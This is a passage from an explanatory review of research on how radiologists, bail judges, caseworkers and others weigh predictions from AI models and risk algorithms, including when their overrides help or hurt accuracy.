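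Kong and colleagues prove that if advice does harm at even odds, it does no good at any other odds. Likewise, if a model does better alone at even odds, it does at least as well alone at any other odds. They prove the full pattern of weak, middling and strong models only when the starting odds are fairly close to even. The odds of a rare disease or of serious harm to a child are far from even.

In Amin and colleagues' version, high overlap can make advice useless however strong the model is, as with the 75% cut-off above. But in Kong and colleagues' version, with even odds and any overlap below 100%, advice from some models helps the person do better than either would alone.

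Amin and colleagues also call automation inevitable as models improve, but that follows only if people never learn to allow for the overlap. The researchers also assume that better models draw more clues from the same pool, which would keep the overlap roughly constant. New kinds of data or a change in what people pay attention to would change the overlap.

### A test with multiple-choice questions

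Kong and colleagues applied their theory to an existing dataset in which online workers answered questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker answered alone, then saw a response from GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, both released in 2024, and answered again. The analysis covers 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers.

Workers were right 61% of the time alone and 82% of the time with advice. GPT-4o alone was right 88.4% of the time, more than the 85.1% for workers who used it. Llama alone was right 78.7% of the time, about the same as the 79.5% for workers who used it.

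Kong and colleagues estimate that workers gave the models only about 29% of the ideal weight. But the researchers measured the strength of each model's evidence by how often it got the same question right in up to 50 attempts. For about 62% of the answers, the model was right every time or wrong every time, which the researchers treated as odds of about 200 to 1. The workers saw only one response, so they couldn't have known how consistent the model was. Someone who knew only each model's overall accuracy would have given it between 25% and 40% of the ideal weight, so the workers may have been less distrustful than the estimate suggests.

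The researchers also simulated a rule for cases where the worker and the model disagreed. It selected the answer more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and the model's record on that question. The rule raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points with GPT-4o but lowered it by 1.4 points with Llama. Kong and colleagues suggest that workers could judge Llama's reasoning, which the rule didn't use.

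The data test the double-counting theory only weakly. They rule out that workers ignored the overlap completely, but leave it very uncertain how aware of it they were. The estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. Given how much the workers trusted the models, a weak model would do harm only if the overlap were above about 86%. Overlap was highest in mathematics, at about 20%, and close to zero in moral reasoning. It is probably much higher when a radiologist and a model examine the same X-ray.

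## What 227 radiologists did with a model's predictions

A radiologist who sees a model's prediction for a chest X-ray has usually looked at the same image herself, so she may well count the evidence in the image twice. Agarwal and colleagues looked for this error in an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. Most worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and 33 worked for a Vietnamese hospital group.

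The radiologists assessed 324 past patients from Stanford's hospitals. For each patient, they used a slider to state the probability of various findings and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The predictions came from CheXpert, an academic model published in 2019 and trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. It used only the image to estimate the probability of each finding.

The researchers independently varied whether radiologists saw the model's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The history contained the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The model never had this information, which can matter a great deal. For example, a cloudy patch on a lung is more likely to be cancer if the patient has no cough.

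Radiologists differ a lot in skill, so the researchers wanted to compare each one with herself. But someone who reads the same X-ray twice may remember it, so the researchers used three designs with different weaknesses.

| Design | Radiologists | What each one read |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 60 patients once each, 15 in each of the four conditions |
| 2 | 33 | 60 patients four times each, once in each condition, in sessions at least two weeks apart |
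| 3 | 35 | 50 patients twice each, first without predictions and then with them |

The two-week gaps seem to have worked, since seeing a prediction in one session didn't move radiologists' answers towards it in the next. In the third design, radiologists first read each case before seeing its prediction, so memory of the prediction couldn't affect that reading. But some of the change in their answers may come simply from reading the case again.

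Most chest findings have no definitive test, so five chest specialists from Mount Sinai, each with at least ten years' experience, assessed every patient. They saw the clinical history but not the model's predictions. The researchers treated a finding as present if the average of the specialists' probability estimates was above 50%. The main analysis covers two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the space around it.

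### Good predictions without better diagnoses

Given one random patient with a finding and one without it, the model gave the patient with the finding the higher probability 85% of the time. It did better on this measure than 78% of the radiologists did. Optimally combining the radiologists' judgments with the model's would have raised the figure to 88%.

The researchers measured error as the gap between a radiologist's stated probability and the panel's diagnosis, counted as 0% or 100%. With only the X-ray, the average error was 22.6 points. Adding the history lowered it by 0.9 points (95% confidence interval roughly 0.1 to 1.7). Adding the predictions raised it by 0.3 points, which is indistinguishable from no effect (roughly −0.5 to 1.1). The predictions did influence the radiologists, moving their answers from 21 points away from the model's to 17. They also slowed the radiologists down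 by about six seconds per patient.

The benefit of the history is less certain than it looks because the panel had read the same history. A misleading note could have swayed both the panel and the participants, making them agree, so the researchers repeated the analysis with other reference diagnoses. The table shows the change in average error, in points, when they added predictions or history to the X-ray. Negative numbers are improvements, and each figure has a margin of error of 0.6 to 0.8 points.

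| Reference diagnosis | Predictions | History |
|---|---|---|
| Panel's average above 50% (main analysis) | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Panel's average above 30% | −0.1 | −1.1 |
| Panel's average probability itself | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| Panel, clear cases only | +0.7 | −0.4 |
| Other participants who had the history | +0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other participants who had only the X-ray | +1.9 | +0.3 |

The history helped most when the reference came from participants who had read the history, and didn't help when the reference came from participants who hadn't. The predictions never lowered the error by more than 0.6 points.

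The model's lead over the radiologists also depends on whose diagnoses are treated as correct. Judged against the other participants' diagnoses, it was more accurate than only 43% or 48% of radiologists, depending on whether those participants had the patient's history. That comparison may favor the radiologists, because they could share habits that the panel lacks. Still, the 78% figure measures only agreement with five specialists from one institution.

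### When advice helped and when it hurt

The average effect was near zero because gains and losses cancelled out. Predictions made radiologists more accurate when the model gave a finding a very low probability, and less accurate when the probability was in the middle of the range. Too few patients had very high predicted probabilities to say much about the effect there. Radiologists who were unsure without the predictions became more accurate with them, while those who were already confident that a finding was absent became less accurate.

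Chance may explain part of the difference between confident and unsure radiologists. A radiologist's answers vary somewhat from one reading to the next. Of the cases she called 5% likely, she will have rated some unusually low by chance, and her answers to these will tend to rise on a second reading, with or without advice. Most of these patients are healthy, so the rise makes the advice look harmful. Sorting cases by the model's prediction avoids this problem, because the prediction is the same each time.

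The measure of error also makes uncertain predictions look worse than they are. If a patient has a 30% chance of a finding, a radiologist who says 10% will be off by 34 points on average, while one who correctly says 30% will be off by 42. Advice that draws people towards the middle is therefore penalised even when the middle is right. But Agarwal and colleagues found the same pattern in the treatment recommendations, and also when they used the panel's average probability as the reference, which largely removes the penalty. Uncertain predictions probably did harm, though it is hard to say how much.

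### How the researchers estimated belief updating

To find out why advice sometimes did harm, the researchers estimated the two weights in the log-odds equation described earlier: *b* for the model's prediction and *d* for the radiologist's own information. They needed cases that the same person had read both with and without the prediction, so this part of the study uses only the second and third designs. It covers 68 radiologists and 11,420 pairs of assessments. The method works as follows:

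1. The probability that a radiologist gave without the prediction stands for her own information.
2. Machine-learning software estimates the right answer for someone who has both sources. It learns to predict the panel's diagnosis from the radiologist's reports and the model's predictions together. The difference between its estimate and her own report, in log-odds, is how far the prediction should have moved her.
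3. A separate calculation gives the distance that the prediction would move someone who treated it as unrelated to her own judgment. This depends only on how common the finding is among patients with that prediction, compared with patients in general.
4. The researchers then look for the weights that best reproduce what she said when she saw the prediction. They use other radiologists' readings of the same case to reduce the influence of chance variation in hers.

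They compared three candidate descriptions of the radiologists. In the last column, a lower number means a better fit.

| Candidate | b | d | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the overlap between the two sources | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.3 |
| Allows for the overlap, one finding at a time | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.2 |
| Allows for the overlap, all findings together | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.3 |

Statistical tests clearly favoured the candidate that ignores the overlap. Its weight on the model is 0.26, so when a prediction seemed to justify multiplying the odds by 10, radiologists multiplied them by only about 1.8. The weight on the model is the smaller of the two in all three rows, so the evidence for automation neglect doesn't depend on which candidate is right.

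The evidence for correlation neglect comes from how well the candidate explanations fit the data, especially when the model's probability was between 20% and 60%. In that range, radiologists raised their own probability on average, while an ideal reasoner would have lowered it. Someone who allowed for the overlap between the model's information and their own, but gave the model too little weight, would also have lowered it.

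The panel found these abnormalities in about 15% of cases, so a prediction of 30% is a warning to someone with no other information, because it doubles the risk. Suppose a radiologist has already noticed a suspicious shadow and put the probability at 40%. If the model accounted for the same shadow and still predicted only 30%, she may have reason to be reassured. If she treats the prediction as fresh evidence, she takes it as a warning and, with the estimated weights, raises her estimate to about 47%.

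The researchers also grouped the unaided assessments by what correlation neglect would imply for each. The table compares the actual change in error, in points, with the changes three kinds of reasoner would have shown.

| If radiologists ignore the overlap, advice should | Share of assessments | Actual change | Ideal reasoner | Automation neglect only | Both errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| help | 25% | −9.5 | −20.8 | −14.3 | −1.8 |
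| help or hurt | 52% | +3.2 | −1.0 | −0.8 | +0.1 |
| hurt | 23% | +4.2 | −8.5 | −6.0 | +2.3 |

Only the combination of both errors predicts the harm in the bottom row. But in the top row, the combination predicts less than a fifth of the actual improvement, and automation neglect alone comes closer. The sorting relies on the radiologists' unaided reports, so chance variation may have exaggerated the actual changes here too.

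The radiologists lowered their probabilities when the model was confident that a finding was absent. Fear of being blamed for missing something, another explanation that Agarwal and colleagues considered, therefore can't fully account for how they used the predictions. That fear would lead them to raise their probabilities but never lower them.

### How secure the estimates are

Radiologists gave an average probability of 23% for findings that the panel diagnosed in 15% of cases. The software in step 2 learns to correct for this and treats the correction as part of the right response to the prediction, though it has nothing to do with the model. A radiologist whose only error is overstating her own suspicions can therefore seem to be misusing the prediction.

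The researchers therefore recalibrated the reports by replacing each stated probability with how often the panel had diagnosed the finding when radiologists gave such answers, then repeated the estimates. The candidate in which radiologists ignore the overlap still fit best, but its weights became 0.60 for the model and 0.64 for the radiologist's own information. These weights are nearly equal, which removes most of the evidence that radiologists favour their own information over the model's and leaves correlation neglect as the better supported of the two errors.

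The estimates changed less in other checks. The weights were 0.26 and 1.07 when the researchers included more specific findings, and a different statistical method gave almost the same estimates as the original. In the November 2025 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues used another kind of machine-learning software and also concluded that radiologists make both errors. But they hadn't registered this part of the analysis in advance, so they were free to choose the method after seeing the data.

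The log-odds equation may not describe well how people respond to advice. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 Americans how likely it was that a person in a photograph was over 21. Participants then saw an AI system's prediction of which side of 21 was more likely and could revise their answer. Their answers hardly changed when the prediction confirmed a confident belief, and changed most when it contradicted one. The type of equation used for the radiologists predicts relatively small changes from confident beliefs, and it fit the data worse than two alternatives.

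The participants in that experiment saw only a verdict, but the radiologists saw probabilities, so the rivals might not do better with them. According to Kovach and colleagues, the equation with correlation neglect outperformed 11 others in the first version of the radiologist study. But a single low weight on the model could still be an average of two habits: ignoring advice that confirms a belief and giving in to advice that contradicts it.

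Even a perfect description of how the radiologists' beliefs changed wouldn't show whether they reasoned badly or reasoned well from a mistaken idea of the model, and Agarwal's team leaves that question open. Before starting, participants saw figures on the model's accuracy and 50 sample X-rays with its predictions, and they learned that it used only the image. In a closing survey, only 16% thought it inaccurate. But to weigh a prediction properly, a radiologist needs to know how often the model is right when it disagrees with her, and the training materials didn't tell her that. Providing this information might fix the problem if the cause was ignorance, but it won't if radiologists can't do the reasoning.

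Weak incentives are a smaller worry. Only some participants could win a $120 bonus for accuracy, and the Vietnamese radiologists, who supplied more than two-thirds of the pairs used to estimate the weights, were not paid. The bonus made no detectable difference to accuracy. When reading without the history, radiologists who could win it moved 5.4 points towards the model, compared with 3.3 for the others, so a little more effort might have reduced the neglect. But a joint test found no significant effects of the bonus on how closely radiologists followed the model. The participants also agreed with the panel as often as the Stanford radiologists who originally read these X-rays for patient care did.

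The model's age is a bigger limitation. A newer model might be uncertain less often, so fewer cases would be of the kind where advice did harm. The experiment can't show whether radiologists would weigh a better model's predictions more sensibly.

### Who gains from advice

On the two main findings, 48% of the radiologists did better with predictions than without. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) looked for ways to tell in advance who would benefit, using 140 of the radiologists and 15 findings. The effect of predictions ranged from raising a radiologist's average error by 1.3 points to lowering it by 1.4 points. Some of that spread is chance, but the differences aren't trivial, because unaided errors ranged only from about 6 to 14 points.

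Years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools did not predict which radiologists gained from AI assistance. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a meta-analysis of three-dimensional breast scans, found no significant improvement from assistance among junior or senior radiologists.

Yu and colleagues found no significant link between radiologists' skill and how much they improved with the model's predictions when they measured skill on one set of cases and improvement on another. When they deliberately used the same readings to measure both, they found a strong link. Reusing the readings makes weak radiologists appear to gain most, because someone who reads a case badly by chance will usually do better the next time.

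Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, suggests that skill does matter once self-knowledge is taken into account. In an earlier experiment he ran with Andrew Caplin and others, using the same over-21 task, less able people gained more from AI. Among equally able people, those whose average confidence was closer to their accuracy gained more.

Martin found the same pattern among all 227 radiologists. He counted an assessment as accurate if it was on the same side of 50% as the panel's. By this measure, the model's predictions raised accuracy from 90.1% to 90.6%. Among radiologists with equal self-knowledge, those who were one standard deviation less accurate gained about 0.7 points more. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose self-knowledge was one standard deviation better gained about 0.5 points more. Less accurate radiologists also tended to have worse self-knowledge,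 which hid much of their extra gain when he looked at accuracy alone.

The link with self-knowledge was no longer significant when Martin used a finer measure of calibration, or when he kept only 140 radiologists, a group that may match the one Yu's team studied. For 13 of the 15 findings, the panel's diagnosis was positive in only about 4% of cases, so someone who marked every finding absent would have agreed with the panel about 96% of the time. The radiologists agreed with it about 91% of the time. They could therefore improve on Martin's measure of accuracy just by reporting fewer findings, and the predictions may mainly have helped those who had been reporting too many.

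*Are You Really Sure?* (2024) gives more direct evidence. The researchers helped participants match their confidence to their actual accuracy. When these participants disagreed with the model, they were more likely to choose whichever answer had the higher confidence, their own or the model's. Their final accuracy was higher than the model's 75%, but their first answers were already right 78% of the time, so they would have beaten the model without its advice.

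Radiologists also differ widely in how often they override a model in their ordinary work. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced approved software for detecting blood clots in the lungs. Some rejected half of the clots it flagged, while others accepted almost all. On average, they rejected 30% at first and 12% by the second year. Rejection rates alone can't show whether they had learned that the software was usually right or had stopped checking.

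## Whether officials' overrides add information the model lacks

A radiologist who rejects half of the clots that software flags may know something about her patients that the software doesn't. Such knowledge is the best reason to let people override a model. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in 1954. A formula that is usually right about a man predicts that he will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore it.

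The broken-leg example is persuasive because the observer is certain of the fact and its consequence is obvious. The formula also could not account for broken legs, because they are too rare in its data. Officials seldom learn anything so decisive. A hotline worker who hears hesitation in a caller's voice gains some information, but it may change the odds only slightly, and the model's recommendation may well still be right.

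Even a decisive fact that the model lacks can improve accuracy only in the cases where it occurs. In an invented example, a model is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and ten of its 100 errors involve such a fact, like a broken leg. An official who correctly overrides the model in only those ten cases will raise accuracy from 90% to 91%.

Suppose she also finds 20 "broken legs" that have nothing to do with the outcome. The model is right in about 18 of those cases, so overriding it loses her a net 16 or so right answers, more than the ten she gained. She can make only about 12 such false discoveries before she does worse than the model. If the model were right just 60% of the time, she could make about 47.

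### Outcomes that nobody sees

Bail records have the same gap as records of the reports that hotline workers screen out, because nobody learns whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*. The records contain outcomes only for people whom officials treated a certain way, and officials didn't choose those people at random.

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and an algorithm would also have released 80, including 70 of the same people. Researchers can see what happened to all 80 people the judge released, but to only 70 of those the algorithm would have released, because she detained the other ten. If she detained those ten because they were dangerous, scoring the algorithm on the 70 will make it look safer than it is.

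Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a way around this for 37,855 bail cases in a large American city. The judges there work in shifts, so which judge a defendant gets depends mainly on when the police arrest him. Within a shift, each judge sees much the same mix of people. The method has four steps:

1. Take all the defendants whose risk scores fall below some cut-off. The algorithm would release all of them at that cut-off.
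2. For each judge, calculate the share of these defendants she released, and the share of those she released who then missed court or were arrested again.
3. Draw a line through the 62 judges' results and extend it to an imaginary judge who releases the whole group. She would have no missing outcomes, so her misconduct rate is the algorithm's.
4. Repeat this for other cut-offs, then compare each judge with the algorithm at the cut-off that releases as many people as she does.

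The effect of a judge's discretion is then:

judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

A positive score means the judge did worse than the algorithm. Holding the release rate fixed makes the comparison fair to judges who are simply stricter or more lenient than the algorithm's designers. A strict judge will override many recommendations to release, but if she ranks defendants by risk as the algorithm does, her score will be zero.

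The method relies on extending the line correctly. It doesn't have to extend far, because many judges released nearly everyone with a low score.

### Bail judges who did worse than the algorithm

The law allowed these judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. The algorithm predicted the same two things, so the judges couldn't justify a bad override by citing another legal goal.

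The algorithm recommended detaining about 16% of defendants, but judges released just over half of them. Judges also detained 12% of the people it recommended releasing. In all, judges overrode the algorithm to release about 9% of defendants and to detain about 10%, so the overrides hardly changed the number of people in jail but did change which people were jailed.

Misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than if judges had released the same number of people by risk score. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and that 69% did worse than if they had picked the same number of people at random. In the 2025 journal version of the study, they report the same 90% and again conclude that most judges' overrides were no better than random.

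The first estimate is much more precise than the second. Its 95% confidence interval is about 78% to 100%, while the interval for the share of judges who did worse than chance is about 41% to 97%.

The estimates even suggest that the judges detained the safer defendants. About 15.9% of the defendants they released missed court or were arrested again, but the researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if judges had released everyone. Together, these figures imply that only about 9% of the detained defendants would have missed court or been arrested again if released. But the margin of error is wide, and the true figure could be around 20%.

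When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. They used this weighting because some of the judges' apparent mistakes might have come from caring more about violent crime than about missed court dates. When defendants were grouped by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm in every group. A more sophisticated algorithm than the one the court used would have beaten 95% of judges.

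The study counts defendants who couldn't pay their bail as detained, so some of the apparent overrides may be cases where judges misjudged what a defendant could afford. The algorithm had no information about that either.

### What the better judges did differently

The researchers split the 62 judges into two groups to learn what set the successful ones apart. The better group includes every judge with less than a 90% probability of being worse than the algorithm, so some of its members probably were worse. Its overall misconduct rate was still 1.5 points below the algorithm's, while the other group's was 3.5 points above.

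The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and at similar risk scores. Years of experience, political party and a law degree made no detectable difference to which group an official was in. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but the researchers tested several characteristics, and one could easily have appeared significant by chance.

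The strongest sign that the better judges had useful private information comes from comparing each group's decisions with its habits. The researchers trained software to predict the judges' decisions from the facts that the algorithm used, then estimated how the judges would have done if they had always decided as predicted. The two groups would have done almost equally well. Departing from their habits improved the better judges' results and worsened those of the worse judges.

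Luck alone is unlikely to explain this pattern, because the judges' results in the first half of the period predicted their results in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise. Luck was a concern because the researchers had sorted the judges by their results, so a judge could have landed in the better group just because the people she released happened to stay out of trouble.

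The information that judges had and the algorithm did not use came mostly from a written report, which listed facts such as whether the defendant had a telephone. Judges usually made up their minds from this report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes and in which they rarely asked the defendant anything. The worse judges were more likely than the better ones to detain people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were also more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult, a charge that did predict misconduct.

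The worse judges sometimes reacted to events that had nothing to do with the defendant. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they released 5.6 percentage points fewer people over their next four shifts, while the better judges' release rate hardly changed. The difference between the groups falls just short of statistical significance if the two estimates are independent, but it illustrates how judges can mistake a vivid fact for relevant information that the model lacks.

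The better judges also attached different conditions to release. They were 9 points more likely to require drug or alcohol treatment and 13 points more likely to order supervision, while the worse judges relied more on money bail. If treatment and supervision prevent misconduct, part of the better judges' success may come from managing risk well rather than from predicting who was risky. That would still be a real contribution, but it wouldn't show that they had private information about the defendant.

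### Swedish caseworkers and two goals

Officials who hand out help often have more than one goal. The Swedish Public Employment Service wants its coaching and training programmes to reach the people most likely to stay unemployed. It also wants to raise employment overall, which means giving the places to whoever would gain most from them. These may be different people, because interview practice may do little for someone with very poor prospects but be all that someone with fair prospects needs.

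The service's model predicts each jobseeker's chance of finding work and recommends a programme for those with the lowest chances. It doesn't estimate who would benefit, so caseworkers could improve on its recommendations even if its predictions were perfect. Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, used 2022 records to test whether they do. Jobseekers book a time for a remote meeting without knowing which caseworker they will meet, which makes the assignment close to random.

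For the first goal, Rambjer adapted the method from the bail study. She measured the share of jobseekers who found work among those whom caseworkers left to search on their own. A higher share means the caseworkers were better at picking out people who could manage without help. The share was 1.3 percentage points lower than it would have been if caseworkers had always followed the model, and only 20% of caseworkers did better than the model.

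For the second goal, she compared caseworkers who often departed from the recommendations with those who seldom did. Jobseekers whose caseworkers often departed from them had lower employment. Caseworkers could differ in other ways that affect employment, but they had few chances to influence it in other ways, since private contractors provide the job-search help and a separate unit monitors the jobseekers. The caseworkers therefore seem to have made allocation worse by both standards.

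Rambjer doubts that poor predictions fully explain this. The service requires caseworkers to record a reason when they depart from a programme recommendation. Jobseekers whose caseworkers cited good prospects found work more often than a random selection of jobseekers would have. Rambjer argues that caseworkers must therefore have had other goals too. She may be right, but her evidence is weak, because a caseworker can predict better than chance and still worse than the model.

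One of those goals may have been fairness. The model recommended programmes to immigrants more often than their job prospects justified, and caseworkers partly corrected this by giving more places to natives. But this reduced employment among natives and didn't change it among immigrants.

### Hotline workers and wrong scores

The best-known evidence in favour of overriding comes from the software fault in Allegheny County. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the model could score a family with a long history as if it had none. De-Arteaga and colleagues reported in 2020 that workers were less likely to follow the wrong scores. The same three researchers later repeated the analysis with more careful statistics, using about 23,600 reports from before and after the county introduced the tool.

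The workers gave the scores some weight. The share of reports they sent for investigation rose from 65% to 77% among those with scores high enough for a mandatory screen-in, and fell from 61% to 49% among the rest.

When the fault made a score too low, workers' odds of screening the report in were still about 1.7 times the odds for reports with the same correct score and no fault. Once these families were investigated, their odds of receiving services or having an old case reopened were about 2.8 times as high. The workers had apparently noticed dangers that even the correct score would have understated.

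The workers may have done less well when the fault wrongly triggered a mandatory screen-in. They sent more of these reports for investigation, and fewer of those investigations led to services, which suggests that some workers deferred to the mandatory label. But there were only 41 such reports, and the increase in investigations wasn't significant by the study's strict standard.

The study has several weaknesses. The fault didn't affect families at random, so the affected families differed from the others. The selective labels problem also remains for the reports that workers screened out. And county staff use their own judgement when deciding whether to offer services, and they may share the hotline workers' assumptions.

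The error was also unusually easy to catch, because workers could still open the records that the model had failed to read, and many had done the job for years without a score. When the software works, the model uses those records too, so the workers have less to add. The study doesn't compare the workers' accuracy with that of the tool alone, so following every score might still have been better, as it would have been for most of the bail judges.

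People don't always catch faulty inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland judges who received miscalculated sentencing recommendations. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high, but they gave lighter sentences when a recommendation for a violent crime was too low.

The later Allegheny analysis also examined how overrides affected different groups. The table shows the share of reports screened in. The last column shows what that share would have been if the tool had made every decision and screened in as many reports as the workers did.

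| Reports involving | Before the tool | Workers with the tool | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Black child | 68% | 62% | 66% |
| No Black child | 59% | 53% | 51% |
| A child in a poor neighbourhood | 66% | 58% | 65% |
| No child in a poor neighbourhood | 61% | 57% | 54% |

The racial gap was 9 points with the workers in charge and would have been 15 points with the tool alone. The workers relied partly on information other than the score, such as what the caller told them. Selective adherence, or following the score more often for one group than for another, doesn't explain the smaller gap.

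A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean better decisions, because the table doesn't show how many children in each group were in danger. Angelova and colleagues made a more informative comparison, between white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct. About a third of the judges treated the two groups more equally than the algorithm would have.

Grimon and Mills's randomised trial also supports giving child protection workers an algorithm, since it found that one reduced the surveillance of Black children. Rambjer cites it as a case where people and algorithms together achieve better outcomes. But the trial gave the algorithm to some workers and not others, so it measured the effect of having the algorithm. It doesn't show whether the workers would have done better or worse by following every prediction.

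*Routinized Deference* (2025), a working paper based on American child-welfare records from 2010 to 2023, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. After counties adopted screening algorithms, the share of investigations that confirmed maltreatment fell by about 15%, and investigations took about a week longer. The paper argues that overworked staff began to follow the scores by default. The drop in confirmed cases is only indirect evidence of this, because it doesn't show which recommendations staff followed. In Allegheny County, the share of investigations that led to services rose from 14% to 17% after the county adopted its tool.

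### Scores that officials disregard

For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) transcribed 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of maltreatment and decided which to investigate. The transcripts give some evidence of what officials were thinking when they overrode a score, which outcome records can't show. The county had randomly chosen some teams to see a score from 1 to 20, which predicted the risk that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years.

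The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and mostly disregarded those in the middle. This is partly sensible, because a score near the average barely changes the odds of removal, whereas a child who scored 20 had a 35% chance of removal, compared with under 5% for one who scored below 9.

The teams also tended to discount scores that contradicted their own assessments, saying that the algorithm put too much weight on a family's past or lacked context. They were claiming to know something relevant that the algorithm missed. Some of these claims may have been correct, but we can't tell which from the transcripts. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed a team's decision. The county had just introduced the tool, so the teams may have come to rely on it more later.

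University admissions officers also seem to give scores little weight. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* by Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), a selective American university scored 19,545 applications with two models of similar accuracy. Each model sorted applicants into ten bands, and the two models placed 73% of applicants in different bands. The researchers randomly chose which score officers saw, so they could test whether a more favourable score helped an applicant without using deliberately misleading scores.

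Where the models disagreed, showing officers the higher score raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.21). Lee and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence that officers relied on the scores. But only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, and the 95% confidence interval extends to about 1.1 points, which would raise an applicant's chance of admission by roughly a quarter. The two scores also differed by only about two bands on average, so the experiment provides little evidence about how officers would react to a drastically different score.

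The officers had good reasons to trust their own judgment. They could read recommendation letters that weren't in the models' data. The models were trained to predict the university's past admissions decisions, so a score was a forecast of what officers would do. The university presented it only as a rough guide to where to focus. Since no applicant is objectively the right one to admit, the experiment can't show whether the officers were right to give the scores so little weight.

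### Why some officials override better than others

Extra information alone doesn't make someone good at overriding. The better and worse bail judges read the same kind of report but differed in which facts they took seriously. When Angelova and colleagues surveyed the judges, the better ones said they gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the worse ones said they gave more importance to demographic facts such as race.

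How often someone overrides a model isn't a reliable guide to whether their overrides add information. Angelova and colleagues cite research by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li in which managers who often overrode a hiring test ended up with worse employees. Among the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' own study, the better and worse groups overrode about equally often.

Experience may have made no difference in the bail court because judges there get so little useful feedback. They face the same selective labels problem as researchers. A judge who wrongly detains someone never finds out, and if she wrongly releases someone who is then arrested, the new case usually goes to a different judge. She may hear thousands of cases over 20 years without learning which of her overrides were mistakes.

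Public scrutiny doesn't seem to improve officials' overrides. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied bail judges facing competitive elections. Just before the vote, the judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, and afterwards they went back to normal. Misconduct rates changed little, which suggests the judges deferred more often without getting better at choosing when to do so.

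Fear of blame may influence whether officials override a recommendation. Albright, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. This fits the idea that judges feel safer releasing someone if they can blame the algorithm when things go wrong. A judge with that motive would follow or override a recommendation based on how the decision would look, which has little to do with whether the recommendation is right.

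Blame can also affect officials who receive a prediction without a recommendation. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) describes an experiment with 86 employment caseworkers in the Swiss canton of Fribourg. For a random half of 3,183 jobseekers, the caseworkers saw a prediction of how long the person would stay unemployed. The canton wanted them to give more help to people who were predicted to stay unemployed for a long time. Instead, they were more likely to arrange an early second meeting with people who were predicted to leave unemployment soon, and those people left unemployment sooner.

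The caseworkers understood the predictions but had a reason to use them differently. Arni and Körtner suggest that a prediction of short unemployment made a long spell harder to excuse, because a supervisor could see that the case should have been easy. A preference for easy cases wouldn't explain the result, because when caseworkers saw no prediction, they didn't put more effort into the jobseekers they themselves expected to find work quickly.

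Officials sometimes override an accurate prediction because the model leaves out something that matters to the organisation. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of shop managers who changed the orders placed by an automatic restocking system. The managers improved on the system by accounting for the cost of handling goods in the shop, which it ignored.

An override based on information the model lacks looks the same in the records as one made out of habit or fear, unless officials have to give written reasons, as they do in Sweden. Those reasons may be excuses, but an agency can test them. If it assigns cases more or less at random, it can compare officials who often give a certain reason with those who seldom do. A bail court could have discovered this way that a missing telephone number is a poor reason to keep someone in jail.

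## Showing how confident the model is

Officials usually have to find their own reasons to doubt a recommendation, but software can give them one by showing how likely each recommendation is to be right. An overall accuracy figure can't do this, because a hotline worker who knows only that a model is right 81% of the time has no more reason to doubt one recommendation than another.

People tend to decide whether to accept an AI system's advice by how sure they feel of their own answer. In an experiment described in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of confidence in their first answer cut the odds that participants would accept conflicting advice by about 42%. With the system's advice, they got only about 50% of their answers right, though they had read that the system had been right about 76% of the time. Relying on confidence is sensible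 only if it is a good guide to accuracy.

### Two things a confidence score can get right

*Calibrated confidence* means stated probabilities that match frequencies, so that recommendations given at 80% are right 80% of the time. For every level of confidence *c*:

P(recommendation is right | stated confidence is c) = c

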